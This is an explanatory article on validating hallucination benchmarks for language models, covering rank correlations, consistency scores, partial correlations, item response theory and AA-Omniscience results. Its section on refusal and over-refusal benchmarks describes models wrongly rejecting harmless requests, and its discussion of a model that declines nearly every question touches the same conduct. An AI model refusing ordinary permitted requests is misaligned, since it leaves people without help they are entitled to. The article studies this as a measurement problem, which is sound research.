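| SimpleQA | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.65 |
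| TruthfulQA | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Combined score | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The pattern makes sense because SimpleQA and TriviaQA ask for facts, as the new test does, while TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. But the new test also uses short answers, as SimpleQA does, and draws on Wikipedia, the source of most SimpleQA answers. A model that memorised Wikipedia well would do well on both, so the correlation of 0.84 does not show how models would rank on questions from other sources or in long answers.

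Some of the disagreement comes from variation between versions of the new test. When Deniz and colleagues generated the benchmark three times, the three rankings had an average tau of about 0.74 with one another, which means that about 87% of model pairs kept their order. The 77.9% agreement with the older tests is therefore better compared with 87% than with 100%. Using more questions would probably help, because two larger sets, with over 4,600 questions each, gave a tau of 0.97.

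The results also depend on which models are compared. The paper's extended table lists 24 models from eight developers, including five versions of Qwen 3.5 and four of Gemma 3. The figures below come from the scores and ranks in that table.

| Model pairs | Number | In the same order on both | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of the 24 models | 276 | 83% | 0.68 |
| Pairs among the models ranked 5th to 18th on the older tests | 91 | 58% | 0.20 |
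| Pairs with at least one model from the top four or bottom six | 185 | 95% | |

The two rankings agree almost completely on which models are best and worst, but agree only slightly more than chance on the 14 in between. Those 14 include DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and Llama 3.3, which someone might want to compare. Their scores lie within about 12 points on the older tests and six on the new one, so small errors can easily reorder them. Pearson's r falls from 0.86 for all 24 models to 0.78 when the two smallest Gemma 3 models are excluded.

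### The choice of reference benchmarks

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 40 benchmarks and found that the choice of models and reference benchmarks can considerably change the result of comparing model rankings. Their software package, BenchBench, is meant to standardise these comparisons.

A later study suggests how large the effect can be. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) ran 14 open models on four reasoning tests, including GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They ranked the models by accuracy and by efficiency, the number of correct answers per 1,000 output tokens.

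| GSM8K compared with | Rho for accuracy | Rho for efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| ProofWriter (proofs) | 0.30 | 0.78 |

Someone defending GSM8K's accuracy ranking could cite its correlation with the logic puzzle ranking, while a critic could cite its correlation with the proof ranking. If they ranked the models by efficiency, the defender would have to cite the proofs and the critic the logic puzzles. With 14 models, the intervals for the two accuracy correlations overlap widely (0.42 to 0.93 and −0.27 to 0.72), so the difference between them may be partly chance. Researchers validating a hallucination benchmark can similarly choose between accuracy and the hallucination rate, and they should decide beforehand which one to compare.

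A reference score that averages several tests can also hide agreement with some of them. The leaderboard that Deniz and colleagues used includes a safety score, the average of nine tests. This score had a tau of −0.02 with their new test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Seven of the nine tests also measure refusal, and their average had a tau of 0.67 with the new test. The other two check whether the model's output contains harmful language, and both correlated negatively with the new test.

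A hallucination score that averages recall with faithfulness could hide agreement in the same way, so each part needs its own comparison. It is best to name the parts in advance, because after a disappointing correlation a researcher can almost always find a subset of tests that agrees better.

The choice of models changed this result too. When Deniz and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the ten models that a second safety leaderboard also covered, the tau for the same nine-test average rose from −0.02 to 0.47, so the average looked moderately good as a reference instead of useless.

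### Consistency scores and their thresholds

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, turned agreement with other benchmarks into a measure of quality. A benchmark's consistency score is its average Kendall's tau with the other benchmarks in the same field:

consistency(B_i) = [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ τ(r_i, r_j), summed over all j ≠ i

Here n is the number of benchmarks in the field and r_i is the ranking of models on benchmark i. Qian and colleagues call a score above 0.7 high, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and below 0.4 low. Without ties, 0.7 means that two benchmarks order 85% of model pairs the same way, and 0.4 means 70%.

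They calculated the score for 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, and knowledge and understanding, none of which tests hallucination. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.79. The knowledge and understanding group combines tests of graduate-level knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence, but its scores were about as high as those for mathematics. EQ-Bench, the test of emotional intelligence, scored 0.75.

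Benchmarks can therefore pass the 0.7 threshold even if they measure quite different things. The 11 models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, so the rankings may have correlated mainly because large models did better than small ones on each benchmark. Differences in general ability can produce the same correlation among hallucination benchmarks. The lower threshold, a tau of 0.4, is not demanding either, since two unrelated benchmarks would reach it about 4% of the time with 11 models.

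A low consistency score is just as hard to interpret. AIME 2024, a set of mathematics competition problems, had the lowest consistency of all 15 benchmarks but the highest overall quality score. The overall score also depends on how well a benchmark separates models and how often a larger model fails a question that a smaller one from the same family answers correctly.

### When disagreement is justified

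Benchmarks can also get high consistency scores because they share a fault. Suppose that four older benchmarks use the same grader, which wrongly flags long but accurate answers as hallucinated, and that each pair of their rankings has a tau of 0.9. A fifth, newer benchmark uses a grader that judges long answers correctly, and its tau with each of the other four is 0.3. Each older benchmark then gets a consistency score of (3 × 0.9 + 0.3)/4, or 0.75, which counts as high, while the new one gets 0.3, which counts as low.

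Something similar may have happened in *CrossCheckGPT*'s experiments with image descriptions. The paper used three methods to rank nine models by how much they hallucinated. It compared each ranking with an average of two established benchmarks, POPE and CHAIR (a test of image captions), and with a human ranking, for which annotators checked 30 descriptions from each model.

| Method | How it checks a description | Rho with the two benchmarks | Rho with the human ranking |
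|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Against further descriptions by the same model | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| CrossCheckGPT, explicit | Against descriptions by several models | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| CrossCheckGPT, implicit | By asking other models to find errors | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The first two methods agree equally well with the established benchmarks, but when judged by people, one is useless and the other is fairly accurate. This discrepancy may arise because the established benchmarks test only whether objects are present, while the annotators checked every fact in a description. With nine models, the intervals for −0.10 and 0.75 still overlap, so this result illustrates the problem more than it proves it.

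Agreement with people who checked the responses carefully is better evidence that a benchmark is valid than agreement with other benchmarks. If a new benchmark passes that check but disagrees with older ones, the researcher should look for the reason before assuming that the new one is at fault. Deniz and colleagues write that researchers cannot tell from disagreement alone whether the models behave differently on new items or the benchmarks are built differently. They suggest looking at where the rankings diverge. If they diverge on only one kind of test, the likely cause is how the tests were built or combined. If they diverge everywhere, the models probably respond differently to the new items.

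Next, the researcher picks a few pairs of models that the two benchmarks clearly rank in opposite orders, randomly samples each model's responses from both benchmarks, and has people label them without seeing the scores. If the human labels reverse the order on one benchmark, its grader or answer key is probably wrong. If they confirm both orders, the benchmarks measure different kinds of hallucination, and a customer should use the one that more closely resembles the intended task.

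## Separating hallucination from general ability and from refusing to answer

Two hallucination benchmarks can rank models similarly without measuring hallucination. Stronger models may do better on both, the benchmarks may share a question format or a grader, or both may give higher scores to models that often decline to answer. To rule out these explanations, researchers test a benchmark's discriminant validity by comparing its results with those of tests that measure other things.

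### Holding general ability fixed

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two benchmarks would agree among models of equal general ability. If X and Y are the benchmarks and G is a score for general ability, it is

r_XY·G = (r_XY − r_XG × r_YG) / √[(1 − r_XG²)(1 − r_YG²)]

Suppose two hallucination tests correlate at 0.7 with each other, and each correlates at 0.8 with general ability. If ability were all they had in common, we would expect them to correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The partial correlation is (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17, so most of the agreement disappears once ability is held fixed.

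A researcher can also compute the partial correlation by fitting a straight line for each test that predicts models' scores from their general ability, then correlating the prediction errors from the two tests. Using ranks instead of scores gives a partial Spearman correlation.

The result depends heavily on how closely the tests follow ability:

| Each test's correlation with ability | Partial correlation when the tests correlate at 0.7 |
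|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.85 | −0.08 |

It is also imprecise. With 20 independent models, the 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.31 to 0.58.

Controlling for an unreliable ability score removes too little of the correlation that ability produces between tests. Suppose two tests share nothing except ability, and each correlates at 0.84 with a model's true ability, so they correlate at 0.7 with each other. Controlling for true ability should reduce that correlation to zero. But if the researcher's ability score has a reliability of 0.8, each test correlates with it at only 0.75, and a partial correlation of 0.32 remains. An average of many varied tests is therefore a better ability score than any single test.

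### When the correction removes a real effect

Some models hallucinate less because they have greater general ability. A model that has learned more facts has fewer gaps to fill with inventions, and one that reads more carefully makes fewer mistakes about a document. If ability explains most of the differences in hallucination between models, two valid hallucination benchmarks will correlate strongly, but their partial correlation controlling for ability will be close to zero. Controlling for ability then removes a real difference in hallucination, because that difference came from ability.

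Which of the two correlations to use depends on the question. A customer who wants few false answers doesn't care whether a model avoids them through knowledge or caution, so the ordinary correlation is the relevant one. The partial correlation matters to someone who wants to know whether a hallucination benchmark adds information to a general ranking. It also matters to a developer who claims that a new training method reduces hallucination, since a larger model might have improved as much without it.

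The correction needs a theory of which abilities should be related. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) makes this argument about tests of abilities such as reasoning. A nomological network, which the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955, is a map of how a concept relates to other concepts and to things people can measure. Freiesleben wants researchers to draw this map before building the benchmark, then check whether the correlations match it.

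His example is a theory of human abilities in which a general factor makes reasoning, memory and other broad abilities correlate. Under this theory, a reasoning test should correlate with a memory test, but if it correlates with emotional intelligence, it may be measuring something it shouldn't. Similarly, a researcher might predict that a closed-book hallucination test will correlate strongly with general knowledge and more weakly with coding. Removing the correlation with knowledge would then remove part of what the test is supposed to measure.

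If the data contradict the theory's predictions, either the benchmark or the theory may be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. He also concedes that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models.

"General ability" may also mostly reflect model size. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examines factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities. When applied to language models, this method produced a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for size. The thesis proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and these abilities determine benchmark scores, apart from measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the proposed model removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than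 ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size. Researchers could use the same structure to separate size from a tendency to hallucinate, but only for language models whose size is public.

### An example with ability held fixed

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, used partial correlations to test the idea that imaginative models hallucinate more. Their benchmark, Whiteboard, scores each response for both imagination and hallucination. New content that the prompt permits counts as imagination, and content without support counts as hallucination. When the task is to solve a problem with a fixed set of tools, for example, using an available tool in an unusual way is imaginative, while using a tool that isn't in the set is a hallucination.

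The researchers gave the same 80 tasks to 79 models from 18 providers. They correlated seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination under three scoring methods, which makes 189 correlations. A correlation counted as a finding only if it remained statistically significant in three tests, after a correction for the large number of comparisons:

1. The ordinary Spearman correlation.
2. A partial correlation that holds fixed any ingredients that both scores use.
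3. A partial correlation that holds general ability fixed.

Only 23 of the 189 correlations passed. In 22 of those, the correlation was negative, meaning that more imaginative models hallucinated less. The ability test makes it less likely that this pattern appeared only because strong models did well on both measures. Most of the other correlations may be zero or too weak to detect.

Whiteboard gives credit for imagination only when the prompt supports the content, so one unsupported detail can both lower the imagination score and raise the hallucination score. This scoring rule produces a negative correlation by itself, which is why it matters to test whether the two scores share components.

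The ability score is a weak point. Tang and colleagues used LMArena ratings, which partly reflect style. For a model without a rating, they substituted the average of its other imagination scores. That average does not measure general ability, and controlling for it may remove some of the variation in imagination they wanted to study. They conclude that imagination is an antidote to hallucination but acknowledge that their correlations do not show causation.

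### Fifty-six benchmarks grouped by concept

The largest recent test of discriminant validity covers many concepts at once. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, using up to 1,000 items from each. They noted what the makers of each benchmark claimed to measure, then grouped similar claims under 11 concepts:

| Type | Benchmarks | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 17 | Reasoning, knowledge, comprehension, summarisation |
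| Safety | 39 | Refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour, bias |

Hallucination is not among them. TruthfulQA is in the knowledge group, and the summarisation benchmarks measure how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary, not whether it is faithful to its source. "Refusal" here means declining a harmful request, not admitting ignorance. The results are therefore not direct evidence about hallucination benchmarks, but the methods apply to them.

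The researchers excluded four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four that mainly tested whether models followed the answer format. The second group included bAbI, whose prompt required a one-word answer even though 52 of the sampled questions needed two words. 47 models scored zero on those questions.

For the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated Spearman's rho between the model rankings from each pair of benchmarks. They compared the average rho for pairs that shared a concept with the average for pairs that did not. To account for related models, they bootstrapped whole model families.

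Capability benchmarks that test the same concept correlated consistently with each other, but often no more strongly than benchmarks that test different concepts. Summarisation was the only exception, so the rankings give little reason to treat reasoning, knowledge and comprehension as separate abilities.

Safety benchmarks of the same concept often correlated poorly with each other. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. However, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same concept.

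Ren, Basart and colleagues had reported a similar problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). According to Desai and colleagues, the paper found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The same could happen with a hallucination benchmark that mostly rewards knowing more facts.

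Desai and colleagues do not control for general ability in either their averages or their item-level results, which they list as a limitation. They suggest removing the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. This would show whether reasoning and knowledge tests still correlate after the strongest shared influence is removed. Like any correction for ability, it could also remove a real effect.

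### Testing whether one score is enough

Two benchmarks can produce similar rankings even though models succeed and fail on their items in different patterns. Desai and colleagues therefore also analysed the individual answers on 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. They used item response theory, which estimates a model's ability and an item's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

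P(correct) = 1 / [1 + e^−(θ − b)]

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers set aside 20% of the answers and fitted two versions of this formula to the rest. One version gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two versions predicted the answers they had set aside.

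Their measure of prediction was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The gain in AUC from using separate abilities shows how different the benchmarks are:

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
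| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

A single ability predicted answers on a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark about as well as it did on two reasoning benchmarks. This supports the finding from the rankings that knowledge and reasoning are hard to tell apart.

An over-refusal benchmark consists of harmless requests that a cautious model might wrongly reject. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, so the two needed separate scores because a single ability could not represent both.

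Hallucination benchmarks could use a similar pair of tests. The first would check whether a model makes something up when it gets questions it cannot answer, and the second whether it declines questions it can answer. A model that declines everything would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

### The relabelling test

A relabelling test checks whether a single benchmark belongs with a different concept from the one its makers claim:

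relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with the other concept − average |ρ| with the claimed concept

The vertical bars denote absolute values, so a strong negative correlation counts as a close relationship. A positive result favours the other concept.

Desai and colleagues applied the test to the accuracy score of BBQ, a social bias benchmark. Earlier research had suggested that this score reflected reasoning. The statistic was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy was more closely related to the reasoning benchmarks than to the other bias benchmarks.

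In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and either mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount. A better score may therefore reflect better reasoning without any reduction in bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

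A second benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, was closer to knowledge than to bias, with a statistic of 0.14. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the comparison after seeing strong correlations with knowledge in the same data. By contrast, for OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, the test strongly favoured the existing label over three capability concepts, with statistics from −0.62 to −0.52.

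In an invented example, a new closed-book hallucination benchmark has an average correlation of 0.75 with knowledge tests and 0.55 with other hallucination tests. The difference of 0.20 suggests that the benchmark mainly measures knowledge. But this result depends on a good comparison group. The nine hallucination benchmarks in *CrossCheckGPT* had an average correlation of only 0.06 with one another, and almost any benchmark would seem closer to knowledge than to a group like that. A researcher should therefore compare recall tests with other recall tests and faithfulness tests with other faithfulness tests.

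### Agreement from a shared format or grader

Benchmarks can also agree because they ask questions or score answers in the same way. Psychologists have tested for this since 1959 with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which they measure each of several concepts by each of several methods. For hallucination, a researcher could test recall and faithfulness with both free answers and multiple-choice questions. Some invented results for the free-answer recall test are:

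| Compared with | Same concept | Same format | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, multiple choice | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Faithfulness, free answers | No | Yes | 0.7 |
| Faithfulness, multiple choice | No | No | 0.3 |

The correlation between two tests rises from 0.3 to 0.5 if they share a concept, and to 0.7 if they share a format. The free-answer recall test would then measure how models handle free answers more than how well they recall facts.

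Existing benchmarks rarely cover every combination of concept and format, so Desai and colleagues used the ones available. Among bias benchmarks, scores for gender and race from the same benchmark were more alike than scores for gender from two different benchmarks, so a benchmark's design apparently affected scores more than the group its questions were about.

They then took the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and predicted the correlation of each pair from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. A larger coefficient means a stronger link with the correlation:

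| How the researchers defined a shared format | Coefficient for format | Coefficient for concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match or model grader | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Model grader or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

Whether two benchmarks both used a model grader predicted their similarity better than whether they tested the same concept. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with the free-answer refusal tests.

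This is weaker evidence against model graders than it looks, because the type of grader mostly varied with the concept being tested. According to the published lists, nine of the ten refusal benchmarks used a model grader, while none of the ten reasoning and comprehension benchmarks did. Of the 190 possible pairs of these 20 benchmarks, only 35 shared a concept but not a type of grader, or the reverse. Most of those 35 either paired reasoning with comprehension, which were hard to tell apart anyway, or included the one multiple-choice refusal test. The large coefficient may therefore partly reflect a difference between refusal and capability.

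The warning still applies to hallucination benchmarks, because many of them use short free answers and a model grader. For example, the close agreement between SimpleQA and the test by Deniz and colleagues may partly reflect their similar design. To measure the effect of the design, a researcher could test the same facts with multiple-choice questions, or have people or a different model regrade the stored answers. If the correlation falls sharply, much of it came from the design.

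Desai and colleagues published their models' answers and scores, so the maker of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on the new items and calculate the correlations without doing a study of this size. Their main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after, though models newer than the ones they tested may behave differently.

### AA-Omniscience and general ability

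AA-Omniscience shows how a hallucination benchmark relates to general ability in practice. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and asks 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The instructions tell models that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues combine the results in the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

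The letters stand for the numbers of correct (c), partly correct (p) and incorrect (i) responses and abstentions (a). The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a correct one raises it, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%.

If A is the accuracy and H the hallucination rate over items not answered correctly, the three measures are linked by

index = 100 × [A − H(1 − A)]

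A model can therefore improve its index by knowing more or by guessing less. These results are from the launch in November 2025, with the last three indices calculated from the rounded rates:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

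In these results, accuracy and hallucination rate measure different things. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered equally many questions correctly, but GPT-5 guessed more often when it didn't have the answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as either, but had by far the lowest hallucination rate.

Jackson and colleagues also compared the Omniscience Index with the company's Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and coding. Minimax M2 and gpt-oss-120b had high Intelligence Index scores but did badly on AA-Omniscience because they hallucinated often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model weaker on general tasks, beat Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast. These cases show that a stronger model is not always more reliable, but they do not show how closely the two indices agree overall.

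Later comparisons of the two indices are harder to interpret. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index includes AA-Omniscience. Part of any correlation between the two indices is therefore automatic. If an index averages ten unrelated tests whose scores vary equally, each test still correlates with the index at 0.32. Controlling for such an index would also remove some of the variation in the hallucination score itself. A researcher should recalculate the ability score without the hallucination benchmark before using that score in a partial correlation.

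The current version of the benchmark, v1.1, dates from October 2026. It drops questions that had become too easy and calls the index the Net Score. Three different models lead on three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figures marked "about" or "at most" follow from the formula that links the measures:

| Model | Net Score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers over all items |
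|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 46 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | below 46 | at most 48% | 4% | about 2–4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but it gives a wrong answer to more than one in five. Gemini 4 Argon rarely gives a wrong answer, but it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. Someone who reported only one of these two rates could call either model the best on this benchmark, depending on the rate they chose.

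Each model's hallucination rate also covers a different set of questions. A model with 68% accuracy can hallucinate only on the hardest third, while a weaker model's rate includes many easier questions. To compare how two models behave when they don't know the answer, a researcher could use only the questions that neither answered correctly.

### A 1% hallucination rate from a model that rarely answers

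In a summer 2026 listing of AA-Omniscience results, Jackson and colleagues reported the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only one billion parameters from the Chinese lab OpenBMB. Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy in the same listing, at 65%.

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), the small model had a low hallucination rate because it declined to answer the vast majority of questions. Its index of −1 and hallucination rate of 1% are possible together only if its accuracy was about 1% or less.

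Someone on the model's discussion page asked whether the result was a mistake, since the model seemed to beat far larger ones. OpenBMB replied that a small model can get a low hallucination rate by often refusing to answer. For this reason, the lab had not advertised the result, and recommended reading the rate together with accuracy and the share of questions answered.

Abstaining was still a sensible policy for this model. Other models of similar size had indices between −70 and −89, and a model with an index of −70 can have answered at most 15% of the questions correctly. A model with so few correct answers should decline most difficult questions. Its low hallucination rate is not evidence of knowledge, or of an ability to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

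The index only partly solves the problem. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but considered such cases rare, because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. About six months later, MiniCPM5-1B came close to abstaining on every question.

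Its successor, MiniCPM5-2B, shows how much the denominator matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempted 29% of the questions. The other figures below are published or follow from the published accuracy, hallucination rate and index:

| Measure | MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers over all items | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong answers over all items | 20% | 69% |
| Hallucination rate over items not answered correctly | 22% | 82% |
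| Wrong answers as a share of correct and wrong answers | 72% | 81% |
| Index | −12 | −53 |

The larger model's hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it, is almost four times as high as the smaller model's. But when the models answer, both are wrong most of the time, and their error rates differ by only about nine points. Most of the difference in their hallucination rates comes from how often they answer.

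### Abstention as a cause of agreement

If two benchmarks both reward abstention, they may rank models alike because some models are more cautious than others. A researcher can hold the abstention rate fixed in the same way as ability, by applying the partial correlation formula again to correlations that already exclude ability. In an invented example, once ability is fixed, two hallucination tests correlate at 0.5 with each other and each correlates at 0.6 with caution, measured by how often models abstain on a separate set of questions. Holding caution fixed as well reduces the correlation between the tests to (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22.

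This correction can also remove a real effect, because abstaining when it lacks the answer is one way for a model to avoid hallucinating. The abstention rate alone does not show whether a model abstains on the right questions. Suppose that two models each know the answers to 40 of 100 questions, abstain on 50, and are wrong whenever they answer without knowing. One abstains only on questions that it cannot answer, while the other abstains at random:

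| Result | Abstains when it does not know | Abstains at random |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Abstained | 50 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate over items not answered correctly | 17% | 38% |

Both models have the same knowledge and abstention rate, so neither ability nor caution explains the difference between them. The difference is visible when accuracy and hallucination rate are read together, because the model that abstains at random loses correct answers as well as wrong ones.

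Researchers cannot tell in advance which questions a real model can answer. They can run the benchmark a second time, requiring an answer to every question, and check the model's accuracy on the questions it declined in the first run. If it gets 10% of those right and 60% of the others, it mostly declined questions that it could not answer. If it gets 40% of both groups right, it was just as likely to decline a question it could answer as one it could not.
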